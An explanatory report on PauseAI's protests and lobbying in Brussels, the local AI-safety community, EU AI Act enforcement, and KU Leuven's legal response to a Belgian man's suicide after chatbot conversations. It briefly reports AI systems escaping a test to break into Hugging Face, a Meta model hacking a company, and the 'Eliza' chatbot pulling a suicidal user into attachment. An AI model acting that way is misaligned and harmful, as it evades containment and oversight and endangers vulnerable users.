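# PauseAI Belgium and Belgian research on AI safety and ethics

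## Brussels as EU capital and its local AI-safety groups

PauseAI is an activist movement that wants governments to agree on an international halt to the development of more powerful general AI until developers can show that it is safe. A Dutch foundation, PauseAI Global, coordinates its national and local chapters. The movement held its first protest in Brussels, against Microsoft, in May 2023, and held a training conference for volunteers there, PauseCon, in February 2026. Its public list of national chapters that month did not include Belgium, so a Belgian group did not necessarily organise PauseAI's activities in Brussels. A group of organisers in Brussels who hold talks and meetups on advanced AI, and researchers at KU Leuven, Ghent University and the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), came to similar concerns outside PauseAI.

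These people work in two overlapping fields. AI safety is work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, in particular by acting against their makers' intentions. AI ethics is work on how AI affects rights, fairness, autonomy and democracy, mostly through systems already in use. Recruitment software that marks down women's CVs is a problem for AI ethics even if it runs exactly as its maker planned. A problem for AI safety is closer to the incident of July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test that should have contained them. The most extreme concern in AI safety is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, which is what motivates PauseAI. Some problems, such as a chatbot that manipulates a lonely user, belong to both fields.

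### The EU institutions and the AI Act in December 2026

Brussels matters to both fields because the European Union makes much of its AI law there. The European Commission proposes EU laws and oversees how companies and governments apply them. The directly elected members of the European Parliament (MEPs) amend and adopt those laws together with the Council, where the national governments sit. The Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models (AI models that can do many different tasks, like the language model behind ChatGPT).

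This law, the AI Act of 2024, mostly concerns particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces, and a class of "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. These are mainly matters of AI ethics.

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on their models the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55, the part of the Act closest to AI safety, adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic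 risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack.

The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year, until 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Gao Ya (高雅) lists the new powers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and insist on access to it, order a company to fix problems, and have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Office used the first of these powers on 24 August, when it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers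 from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who acts as a representative of such providers, had found the Office "very cooperative" until then.

Whether the Office has the staff for the job is less clear. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, and urged the Office to use its powers more actively, as Gao reported.

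Parliament also voted in June 2026 for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the first major revision of how the Act takes effect. The omnibus kept the timetable for general-purpose models but delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also lightened obligations for smaller organisations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* (2026) explains, and added the ninth ban, on AI that produces child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time. As of December 2026, the Commission can enforce the part of the Act closest to AI safety, but because of the delay, much of the part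 closest to AI ethics does not yet apply.

### The call to seed AI Safety Brussels

The local AI-safety community began with people who were not campaigning for a pause. The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which connects researchers and organisers across the continent, joined with members of EA Belgium to look for founders of a new group. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Gergő Gáspár, co-director of ENAIS, who had already founded an AI-safety group in Hungary, wrote *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels* on behalf of the project. This was probably in 2024, since a reader's reply refers to "the new AI Office". The local partners were Tom Dugnoille, a software engineer who organised EA Brussels, and Armand Bosquillon de Jenlis, a computer engineer and independent researcher on AI policy.

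Gáspár thought Brussels had several think tanks doing good work on AI safety but no group with paid staff to bring people together or reach newcomers. To the organisers' knowledge, it had no university AI-safety group either. It had many senior people, but they were too busy with their own work to teach others. The plan was therefore for a paid organiser to run introductory courses for professionals, perhaps for hundreds a year, and help them get jobs where they could affect policy. The organiser could also recruit students across the city to start university groups, and hold meetups, possibly including the kind of invitation-only dinners that an organiser in Washington had found useful.

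The group would not ask people at the European Parliament for meetings, because Gáspár thought the existing think tanks were better placed to do that. This fits with a warning in the same call that the risks of starting a group were "significantly higher" in Brussels than in other cities because of its importance to AI policy. Gáspár did not explain what might go wrong. The most likely concern is that officials in Brussels who meet one badly prepared enthusiast may be slower to listen to the next person who raises AI safety, including people from the think tanks. The organisers took the worry seriously enough to ask for criticism of their strategy, and they invited anyone who thought the project would do more harm than good to write in, anonymously if they liked.

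A job notice followed in December 2024, according to *Building the field of AI safety*, a running log of posts on the EA Forum. ENAIS's *Executive Director for AIS Brussels* describes a post of 20 to 40 hours a week at €80,000 to €120,000 gross, with the first programmes to run from early 2025. But the funding had "not yet been secured", and ENAIS was collecting names partly to see who might be interested.

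Probably nobody got the job, at least in that form. Notices for later meetings list no director or paid staff of AI Safety Brussels. They do list Dugnoille, an organiser at EA Belgium according to Dugnoille's own forum profile. They also mention "support" from a larger non-profit but don't specify whether it covers wages, so someone may be paid to organise under a different arrangement.

Belgian student groups are also hard to find. Alignment Ecosystem Development's *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory maintained by volunteers, had no Belgian entries on 30 March 2026, while it listed groups at the Dutch universities of Groningen, Delft, Amsterdam, Utrecht, Tilburg and Nijmegen. The directory is clearly incomplete, since it omitted AI Safety Brussels, which had been co-hosting meetings for months. A small reading group in Leuven or Ghent could easily be missing too, but omissions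 are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two countries.

### From meetups to the Brussels AGI Collective

Events were the part of the plan that worked. The larger non-profit was BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and helps its graduates find jobs. In the summer of 2025 it held *AI Safety Meet-Up Brussels*, which it billed as its "first community gathering in Brussels". Twenty-five people had signed up for the event, an evening of drinks above a café. Its calendar lists AI Safety Brussels and Dugnoille as co-hosts, so the name from the 2024 call was still in use, though it is unclear whether the role was paid.

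The drinks soon included talks. On 14 October, two researchers from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, presented five scenarios for the future of AI, ranging from slow progress to breakthroughs that outpace human oversight. BlueDot Impact's *AI Futures* advertised the evening as open to everyone.

The meetup on 10 December 2025 was about the "Brussels effect", legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the way EU rules spread far beyond the EU without any treaty. The European market is too big for most companies to give up, and it is often cheaper to make one product that meets the strictest rules than a separate version for each region. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, since their own companies already follow them. The usual example is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and one of the three speakers drew lessons from it. The others covered how people abroad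 see the AI Act and how experts turn it into technical standards. BlueDot Impact's *Brussels AI Safety Meetup* notice also gave the reasons for doubt: most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and the technology moves faster than the institutions. According to Luma, which handled registration, 62 people went. BlueDot Impact's calendar again lists Dugnoille and AI Safety Brussels as hosts.

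The Commission can bar a model from the European market, which gives foreign developers a reason to comply in Europe. They may still behave differently elsewhere, and they can also delay a model's European release or not release it there at all.

The meetup on 23 February 2026 was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which BlueDot Impact's *Brussels AI Safety Meetup* notice describes as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. Two contributors to the report *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* were due to present it. According to the report, AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, and Europe has little leverage over the companies and countries building it. It recommends a further report, led by somebody of "exceptional political authority", to give the EU a strategy. On Luma, 47 people were listed as signed up for the meetup.

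By April the host had become the Brussels AGI Collective, supported by BlueDot. Its first known evening, Brussels AGI Collective's *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* on 2 April, was about Europe's shortage of AI specialists and had a Luma count of 82, the highest of the series. Brussels AGI Collective's *Future-Proofing Europe*, on 2 June, featured David Janků, lead author of a Centre for Future Generations report with twenty policy options meant to work whether AI progress stalls or accelerates sharply. Brussels AGI Collective's *Europe 2031*, on 24 June, was a talk on a scenario in which the EU underestimates AI and ends the decade poorer and dependent on Washington. nomad.watch's *Europe 2031* listing names the hosts as David Timis, who moderated all three evenings, and Tom Dugnoille, so the same local organiser was still involved about two years after the first call.

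The Brussels AGI Collective has also brought AI safety and ethics together by holding a panel on AI and cybersecurity with the network Women in Safety and Ethics. The Collective's *Smarter Attacks, Stronger Defence?* page shows that 79 people attended.

### What the capital does to local advocacy

The EU institutions attract campaigners from abroad. PauseAI, for example, held its first protest in Brussels and returned for PauseCon, though it had no listed Belgian chapter. The attraction should be stronger since August 2026, when an EU office gained the power to take a general-purpose model off the market. That is the closest thing in Europe to the pause PauseAI wants, although the office can act only on legal grounds and against one model at a time. But foreign attention has not obviously produced a local campaign. BlueDot held its evening on AGI in Brussels on the last day of PauseCon, and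 its notice for the event did not mention the conference.

The capital may also draw local talent into professional policy work, which the organisers themselves encouraged. The first objective in the ENAIS job notice was to channel people into influential roles. Other programmes were already doing this. A former participant replied to the 2024 call with a description of an eight-week fellowship on EU policy that accepted 12 of about 300 applicants. Many of those 12 went on to six-month internships at think tanks or campaign groups. Talos Network now trains about 50 people a year in a similar way, including a week in Brussels. Someone in the city who cares about AI safety has an established route into a think tank, but hardly any into a student group or street protest. The effect on local campaigning is plausible but unproven, because the record contains no known case of a Belgian who would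 have campaigned but took a policy job instead. The fellowships also recruit well beyond Belgium, and Dugnoille, an engineer who kept organising, is a small counterexample.

There is much better evidence that the capital turns attention from Belgian to EU politics. Every political talk in the series was about Europe rather than the Belgian government. Effective Altruism Belgium also focused on the EU when it acted independently. In November 2025 it advertised *Help Shape EU Policy*, a workshop to help participants answer Commission consultations, including one on reporting AI incidents. This focus makes sense because the rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, are made at EU level, and a Belgian minister can do little about them alone. There is still a city-level audience, as FARI (2026), a Brussels AI institute, drew more than 800 people to a conference called "Brussels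 Capital of AI?".

The neglect matters because national authorities will do much of the enforcement when the high-risk rules take effect. Gao reported that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. A Belgian group could press parliament, a short walk from the Commons Hub where the Collective meets, on whether Belgium will have a competent regulator in time.

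## PauseAI's protests and lobbying in Brussels, 2023 to 2026

### The Microsoft protest of May 2023

PauseAI's demands in Brussels have gone far beyond a competent national regulator. It held its first public action at lunchtime on 23 May 2023, outside Microsoft's Innovation Center in Rue Montoyer. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Joep Meindertsma had founded the movement in Utrecht that month, after putting his job on hold because he was concerned about existential risk.

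The protesters chose Microsoft because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but they addressed their demand to governments, and "the EU, specifically". PauseAI (2023) argued that AI companies will not stop voluntarily, because they would lose ground to competitors, so governments have to impose a pause. It argued that a national pause would also be difficult, because no government wants to be the first to hold back its own companies. PauseAI therefore wanted an international agreement, and it wanted governments to start by holding a summit on the risks of AI.

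"Only a handful of people" came, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 funding appeal by Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes. Both work for PauseAI, but they had no reason to understate the turnout.

Governments did hold a summit within six months, at Bletchley Park in England, and PauseAI protested outside it. They did not agree on a pause there, and there is no sign that the Brussels protest had anything to do with the summit. In its 2023 press release, PauseAI also warned that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could not yet hack effectively, but that this skill might be "only a few innovations away". That warning has held up well, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face three years later.

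### Do half of AI researchers expect a 10% chance of extinction?

PauseAI began the same press release with the claim that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance that superhuman AI would end humanity. It asked readers whether they would board a plane if half of the plane's engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

The figure comes from the 2022 *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. They wrote to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied, about 17% of those contacted. Only 162 people answered the question behind PauseAI's claim, which was about the probability that humans' inability to control future advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median answer was 10%, so about half did give 10% or more.

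PauseAI's claim is therefore roughly right about a small group of researchers. It is less accurate about "the end of humanity", since the question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. The wording also mattered a lot. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause the same outcome, without mentioning control, the median fell to 5%. The second question covers everything in the first, so the answers should have been at least as high.

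Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a much larger survey a year later had the same result. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) again reported medians of 5% and 10%, this time from 2,778 respondents. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, so PauseAI's "half" is at the top of the range. Most respondents probably had no settled number in mind, and the mention of lost control made a disaster easier to imagine.

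The plane comparison has the same problem. Aircraft engineers can draw on tests and decades of crash records, while AI researchers are guessing about a machine that nobody has built, and most of them do not study the risk. Their guesses could be far too high or far too low. The surveys are good evidence that serious concern about extinction is common in the field, but they are not a reliable measure of the risk.

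### PauseCon and the European Parliament conference

PauseAI returned to Brussels in February 2026 with many more people and a much better-known speaker. Its first PauseCon, held in London in June 2025, had inspired a Belgian volunteer, Didier Coeurnelle, to initiate and fund the next one in Brussels. PauseAI UK ran the Brussels event on behalf of PauseAI Global.

Coeurnelle campaigns mainly for longer lives. According to Longevity Alliance's *Didier Coeurnelle (Belgium)*, he co-chairs Heales, a non-profit promoting research into ageing, and is vice-president of AFT-Technoprog, a French association focused on technologies that could extend and enhance human life. He has also been active in environmental movements for more than 20 years. This is an unusual background for someone funding a campaign to halt a technology, especially as some longevity campaigners hope AI will speed up medical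 research.

The conference was planned for December 2025. PauseAI's *PauseCon Brussels 2025* (2025) advertised training in community building and digital organising at the Muntpunt library, followed by flyering and "our biggest ever protest". Several attendees and speakers could not come so close to Christmas. According to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament* (2025), moving the event to 21 to 23 February 2026 allowed Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, to take part. About eighty people from fifteen countries attended, according to da Rui and Fournes.

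On the last day, PauseAI and the Czech MEP Ondřej Kolář hosted a conference inside the European Parliament. Eight of the 720 MEPs attended, along with aides and journalists. There seems to be no independent account of what the MEPs said. The quotations come from PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, so PauseAI chose which remarks to publish.

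Some of the speakers' figures were questionable. Russell said that most experts put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, only about half of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, even on the question that drew the highest estimates. The survey questions did not assume that anyone builds superintelligence, as Russell's figure did, so the real gap may be smaller. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei said the International Monetary Fund expected AI to replace 60% of roles in advanced economies. The IMF estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs there, and that roughly half of those might benefit.

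Fournes, a former machine-learning engineer who became PauseAI's CEO after running its French chapter, argued for a treaty. He called the AI Act important but said it was not designed for a race to superintelligence. He also faced the objection that the United States would refuse to join a treaty, since Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, had just said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

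Fournes answered that the Paris climate agreement came about despite years of American resistance, and that the GDPR, without American participation, changed how companies around the world handle data. He argued that once enough countries build a credible framework, even reluctant powers come under pressure to follow it, and a later American government may join.

The Paris comparison is weak. The Obama administration helped negotiate the agreement and joined it, and Donald Trump later took the United States out twice. Countries also set their own targets under it and face no penalty for missing them. The agreement still does some good because every tonne of avoided emissions helps the climate a little, but a pause that one leading developer ignores might achieve almost nothing. The GDPR, the usual example of the Brussels effect, is a better precedent, but a pause would also have to stop a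 company from training a model in Texas that it might never sell in Europe.

Fournes's strongest argument was about hardware. Factories that make the most advanced AI chips need machines from the Dutch company ASML, which use optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany. "This is not leverage we need to create – it already exists," he said. No other company makes the most advanced of these machines, so cutting off supplies would seriously slow the construction of new chip factories, but it would not shut down existing data centres. The Dutch government, not the EU, decides on export licences, and ASML relies on American components, which also gives Washington leverage.

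The MEPs were sympathetic but mostly careful. Kolář said AI was "a great servant but a terrible master" and warned that "something terrible might happen" unless the pace of development was regulated. Victor Negrescu, a vice-president of the Parliament, thought the EU could still influence how the world governs AI. Benifei called a loss of control a real threat and argued that the code of practice, which helps model providers comply with the AI Act, could extend to systems that companies use only internally.

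The Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont came closest to PauseAI's position when she said that "political momentum is gathering towards a moratorium on AI development", but she also wanted to work with the heads of AI companies on a framework. According to PauseAI, none of the four promised to propose a pause.

That afternoon about 100 people demonstrated on Place du Luxembourg, outside the Parliament. PauseAI (2026) had announced that the centrepiece would be a large black box representing AI systems that nobody fully understands or controls. The main demand was for the EU to start negotiating a global treaty to pause frontier AI beyond the current state of the art until safety research makes demonstrable progress. About 80 people had come to PauseCon, so most of the crowd were probably its attendees, many of them from abroad. PauseAI had planned flyers in English and French but not in Dutch, the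 first language of most Belgians. Five days later, about 300 people joined a march in London that PauseAI co-organised.

### Whether politicians need to see voters first

PauseAI thinks politicians need pressure from voters as well as good arguments before they will act. Da Rui and Fournes imagine an expert giving an excellent briefing to an MEP, who more or less believes it but does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting, and none of her voters write to her about AI. If they had been writing for six months, the same briefing might have worked. PauseAI therefore leaves most of the policy drafting to other groups and tries to organise voters whom politicians can "see and count". It also wants this movement in place before a sudden event, such as an AI disaster, so that it can use the event to press for a treaty.

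The post uses Bricmont as its real-life example but describes her position in two ways. In the summary, an MEP agreed with PauseAI but "could not act without public support". Later in the post, Bricmont agreed and "asked for more public support". The second version proves much less, because politicians often ask campaigners to bring more people even when they don't intend to act. An MEP can also put a written question to the Commission without public support.

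If the theory is right, where the crowd comes from also matters. Bricmont belongs to Ecolo, the French-speaking green party, so she depends mainly on French-speaking Belgians for re-election. Volunteers from fourteen other countries can show that the movement is international, but can put little electoral pressure on her.

In an EU survey published in June 2026, 80% of Belgians agreed that AI development should be carefully regulated for safety, even if this constrains developers, the same share as the EU average (The Brussels Times, *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*, 2026). Only 18% wanted as few restrictions as possible, slightly more than the 15% across the EU. But none of the reported questions was about extinction or a pause, and the 80% could easily include people who are happy with the AI Act. When asked about obstacles to using generative AI, Belgians most often mentioned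 inaccurate information (40%) and privacy (37%). They were also more worried than other Europeans about its environmental impact (26% against 20%).

These figures fit PauseAI's view that concern is widespread but does not decide how people vote. Rob Wiblin (2026) similarly argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities want more careful development, but the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. The survey's timing also helps PauseAI's case, because it came out a day after Parliament approved the omnibus that delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. General support for careful regulation had not prevented the delay.

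It is harder to show that an organised public would change the result. A reader who works with CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, gave da Rui and Fournes a good counterexample. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model without any visible public campaign. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without organised public support, but argued that a decision one leader makes overnight can be reversed just as quickly. The model did return within three weeks. Da Rui and Fournes also admit that countries agreed on earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong movement behind them. They think AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain by continuing.

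Da Rui and Fournes say that letters from voters impress politicians because the writers took the time to find out whom to contact and what to say. Yet their new tool, Activoice, lets supporters send a personalised email in under a minute. It will increase the number of emails, but an MEP's office that learns how easy they are to send may reasonably give each one less weight.

According to da Rui and Fournes, the conference led Benifei to suggest extending the code of practice towards conditional limits on development above certain levels of capability. They mention no other political result. Such an extension would be a real step towards a pause. After the Hugging Face break-in, Benifei complained that the AI Office was making too little use of its existing powers, which is a more modest demand.

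### PauseAI Belgium and the money

A Belgian chapter now appears to exist. Da Rui and Fournes write that PauseCon attendees founded PauseAI Belgium within weeks of the conference. The February list of chapters does not include it, but that list predates the conference. Da Rui and Fournes do not say who leads the chapter or how many members it has, and there is no known case of it lobbying a Belgian politician.

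PauseAI expects its national chapters to handle lobbying and media work in their own countries, usually with volunteers. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, according to da Rui and Fournes, and 152 professors signed its call for red lines on AI. The French chapter has over a hundred paying members and its own paid staff. A Belgian chapter with even a fraction of that activity could test PauseAI's theory on Bricmont by getting her voters to write to her for six months and seeing what she does.

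PauseAI Belgium may not get much help from the central organisation. PauseAI has operated on less than $600,000 in total since 2023, including a grant from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence. In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes warned that the money would run out in October. The organisation needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and hold two PauseCons a year, and about $1 million to expand as planned.

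In a reply under the same post, PauseAI said it had been told of a significant donation that should fund it for another two months, until about December 2026. If the money runs out, it plans to go back to being run by volunteers. A commenter from PauseAI Australia wrote that the Australian chapter's volunteers would carry on regardless. A volunteer-run Belgian group probably could too, though with less training and fewer materials.

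There is no sign yet of a lasting solution to the funding shortage. On 25 November, in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026) still described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety and wanted more money to reach them within weeks rather than months.

### Present harms and the August petition

Some Belgian critics think that campaigns like PauseAI's already get too much attention. Jan Walraven's *Doomerism does not dominate the AI debate by coincidence* (2026), published in the Belgian investigative outlet Apache, responds to the events of that autumn. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI would escape human control. The company's CEO then called for slower development, and the heads of the big AI companies reached an agreement of little more than 300 words at the White House. Drawing on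 independent researchers, Walraven argues that the companies' warnings have little concrete evidence behind them and make AI look more powerful than it is, while people overlook the damage it is already doing to the environment and climate.

The point about evidence is partly right. Nobody can show that AI will cause extinction, and the surveys of researchers are mostly guesswork. But Walraven writes that OpenAI's agents "purportedly" hacked Hugging Face, although OpenAI has confirmed the break-in. An AI system that escapes a test and attacks a real company is concrete evidence for the weaker claim that developers cannot reliably control their models.

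The evidence on distraction goes against Walraven, at least for individual readers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. But newspapers and parliaments have limited space and time, so one topic could still crowd out another there.

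Walraven also objects to the philosophy that ever more powerful AI is unavoidable. This may be a fair criticism of the companies, but PauseAI shares it. Da Rui and Fournes call the belief that nobody can stop AI "a powerful self-fulfilling prophecy".

PauseAI does not seem to have replied to Walraven directly, but it already campaigns on present harms. In 2026 it ran a campaign on jobs as a way to introduce people to catastrophic risk, and it organised the London march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms. Some supporters think this has gone too far. One participant in the march complained under da Rui and Fournes's post that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned existential risk. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other problems with AI.

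Others in Brussels protested about those problems without asking for a pause. Extinction Rebellion's *[Legal protest] People's Summit on Dataclouds and Energy* (2026) invited people to gather on 25 March opposite a data-centre conference at the Hotel Le Plaza, where a ticket cost €1,499. Discussion questions included what new data centres would do to water and electricity bills, who should own AI, and how to remove the AI button from WhatsApp. A pause on training more powerful models would only partly address the concerns about data centres, because companies also need them to run existing models.

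On 17 June a coalition including Greenpeace International, European Digital Rights and the campaign group WeMove Europe protested outside the Commission against the influence of big technology firms, according to The Brussels Times. The protesters wanted the EU to defend its existing laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act.

Two months later, in August 2026, WeMove Europe launched *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!*, a petition to the EU institutions and member states, after a Meta model hacked a real company. The petition calls for a temporary pause on the most powerful AI until countries draft a global treaty, as well as stronger data protection and legal liability for harm. It also mentions innocent people in handcuffs and links to a story about a wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition error. The petition names PauseAI as a partner, so it is not independent support for the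 pause, but it gives the demand access to a network of more than 700,000 people.

WeMove Europe asks each signatory for their country and postcode, and says it may pass names and countries to the institutions. It could therefore tell Bricmont how many Belgians have signed, which would begin to answer her request for more public support.

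## KU Leuven: the 2023 letter on manipulative chatbots and safety rules for learning agents

Researchers at KU Leuven have mostly tried to make AI safer through law and technical research rather than by asking for a pause. In 2023, legal scholars at the university campaigned against manipulative chatbots after a Belgian man's death. The same year, computer scientists there published a method for building safety rules into AI agents that learn by trial and error.

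### The chatbot death of 2023

On 28 March 2023 the newspaper La Libre reported that a Belgian man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with "Eliza", a chatbot on the American app Chai. He was a father of two who had become very anxious about climate change. La Libre's journalists read the conversations and found that Eliza almost always followed his reasoning, tried to convince him that he loved the chatbot more than his wife, and did not try to dissuade him when he shared suicidal thoughts. Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* summarises the report.

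His widow, who spoke anonymously, was convinced that he would still be alive without Eliza, and his psychiatrist agreed. They could not know this for certain, and his widow had already worried about his mental state before the intense conversations began.

Tim Verheyden, a journalist at the Flemish public broadcaster VRT, was more sceptical. In *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (2023), he wrote that VRT had heard about the case weeks earlier but could not examine it independently. VRT journalists had asked an intermediary whether the man had earlier psychological problems, might have been psychotic, or was taking medication that can affect behaviour. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive and sensational.

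There is therefore good evidence that the chatbot responded badly to a suicidal user, but not that it caused his death. The evidence of a bad response is enough to justify better safeguards. Chai's founder told La Libre that the app now sent people who expressed suicidal thoughts a message about prevention services. But eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, later found that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages.

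Mieke De Ketelaere, who teaches AI ethics at Vlerick Business School, had put La Libre in touch with the widow and sat in on the interview. Lovens (2023) reports in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* that De Ketelaere suspected people were manipulating users through Eliza, partly because it used human-sounding phrases such as "Oh, God no". This is weak evidence, because language models learn from human writing and produce such phrases on their own. De Ketelaere argued much more convincingly that a drug company has to test for side effects before it sells a treatment, while Chai had put a chatbot in front of vulnerable people without doing anything similar.

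### The open letter and the complaints against Chai

Within days, De Ketelaere joined Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar and philosopher at KU Leuven, and other Belgian academics in publishing an open letter, *We are not ready for manipulative AI*. They warned that people can become emotionally attached to a chatbot even if they know it is a machine. They wanted the public to learn about this risk and the EU to adopt stricter rules. In the La Libre interview, De Ketelaere had called for the AI Act to ban chatbots or classify them as high-risk.

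An open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models was also circulating at the time. Verheyden noted that several Belgian scientists had signed it. But no KU Leuven researcher has a confirmed link to PauseAI itself. The closest candidate is Raphaël Weuts. PauseAI NL announced him as a remote speaker on European AI law at its founding event in Amsterdam, but did not name his employer.

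Smuha and De Ketelaere also helped form SAICC, a small group of AI and privacy experts that tried to use existing law against Chai. Another member, Pierre Dewitte of KU Leuven, explains the strategy in *The risks of AI companion chatbots*. The AI Act was still years from enforcement, while data protection and product safety law already applied. The group chose Chai because the company let outside developers build chatbots and rewarded them for user engagement rather than safety.

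Dewitte and De Ketelaere sent the first complaint to the Belgian data protection authority in April 2023. The second, SAICC's *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023), went to the federal economy ministry in June. In it, the group argued that Chai had breached the general duty to sell safe products. The group doubted that the company had assessed the risks before launch, and pointed out that children could use an app supposedly meant for people aged 17 and over. It also said that advertising the chatbots as "friends" without warning users about sexual, false or violent messages was misleading.

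Neither complaint has led to a known decision. Other regulators have acted against similar companies, though not very forcefully. Italy's data protection authority fined Character.AI €158,000 in 2026, partly for not adequately protecting minors, according to the OECD's *Italian Privacy Authority Fines Character.AI for Data Protection and Child Safety Failures* (2026).

### What the law now covers

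The AI Act meets some of the letter's demands. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission's 2021 draft covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's age or disability. Under the final ban, an authority does not have to prove that the company intended harm.

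The authority would still have to show that the chatbot used a manipulative technique and that this seriously impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision. That will often be difficult, because the conversations are private and any influence may build up over weeks.

Companion chatbots are also not on the Act's high-risk list. Their makers mainly have to ensure that users know they are talking to a machine. That requirement would probably not have helped the man in the Belgian case. He seems to have known already, since he hoped that Eliza would save humanity through artificial intelligence.

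Liability law has improved too. A revised EU directive on defective products, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers death and medically recognised psychological harm, and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. That could help a bereaved family, but only with products that reach the market after that date. The Commission dropped a separate directive on AI liability in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* argues that the EU should bring it back, at least for chatbots, and define what companies owe to people who confide in their chatbots.

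### Smuha's three kinds of harm

Even perfect liability rules would only help people who can show that an AI system harmed them. Before the Chai case, Smuha (2021) had argued in *Beyond the individual* that this leaves out an important type of harm. The paper distinguishes three types and defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest.

Individual harm affects an identifiable person, such as someone wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to individuals who share a characteristic, as when recruitment software marks down women's CVs. Societal harm affects an interest that everyone shares, such as democracy, equality or the rule of law. If AI-generated lies swing an election, even citizens who never saw them have to live under the resulting government.

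Law that relies on individual complaints tends to miss the third type of harm, which can be large even when nobody has a good reason to complain. A voter may not know that an AI system influenced the campaign, and even one who does know has probably lost too little personally to go to court. Some people may be happy with the system because it works in their favour.

Smuha therefore looked to environmental law, which deals with a similar problem in pollution. A factory may seriously damage a river without measurably harming any one neighbour. Smuha proposed mandatory impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects on society, and rights to information, participation and access to justice that do not require proof of individual harm.

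The AI Act adopted parts of this. Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, even if they aren't a victim. Public bodies must also assess how some high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights. But a complaint must concern a breach of the Act, and lawful systems can also harm society. *Collective Societal Risks*, published in 2026 by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), describes the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems as a blind spot in EU rules.

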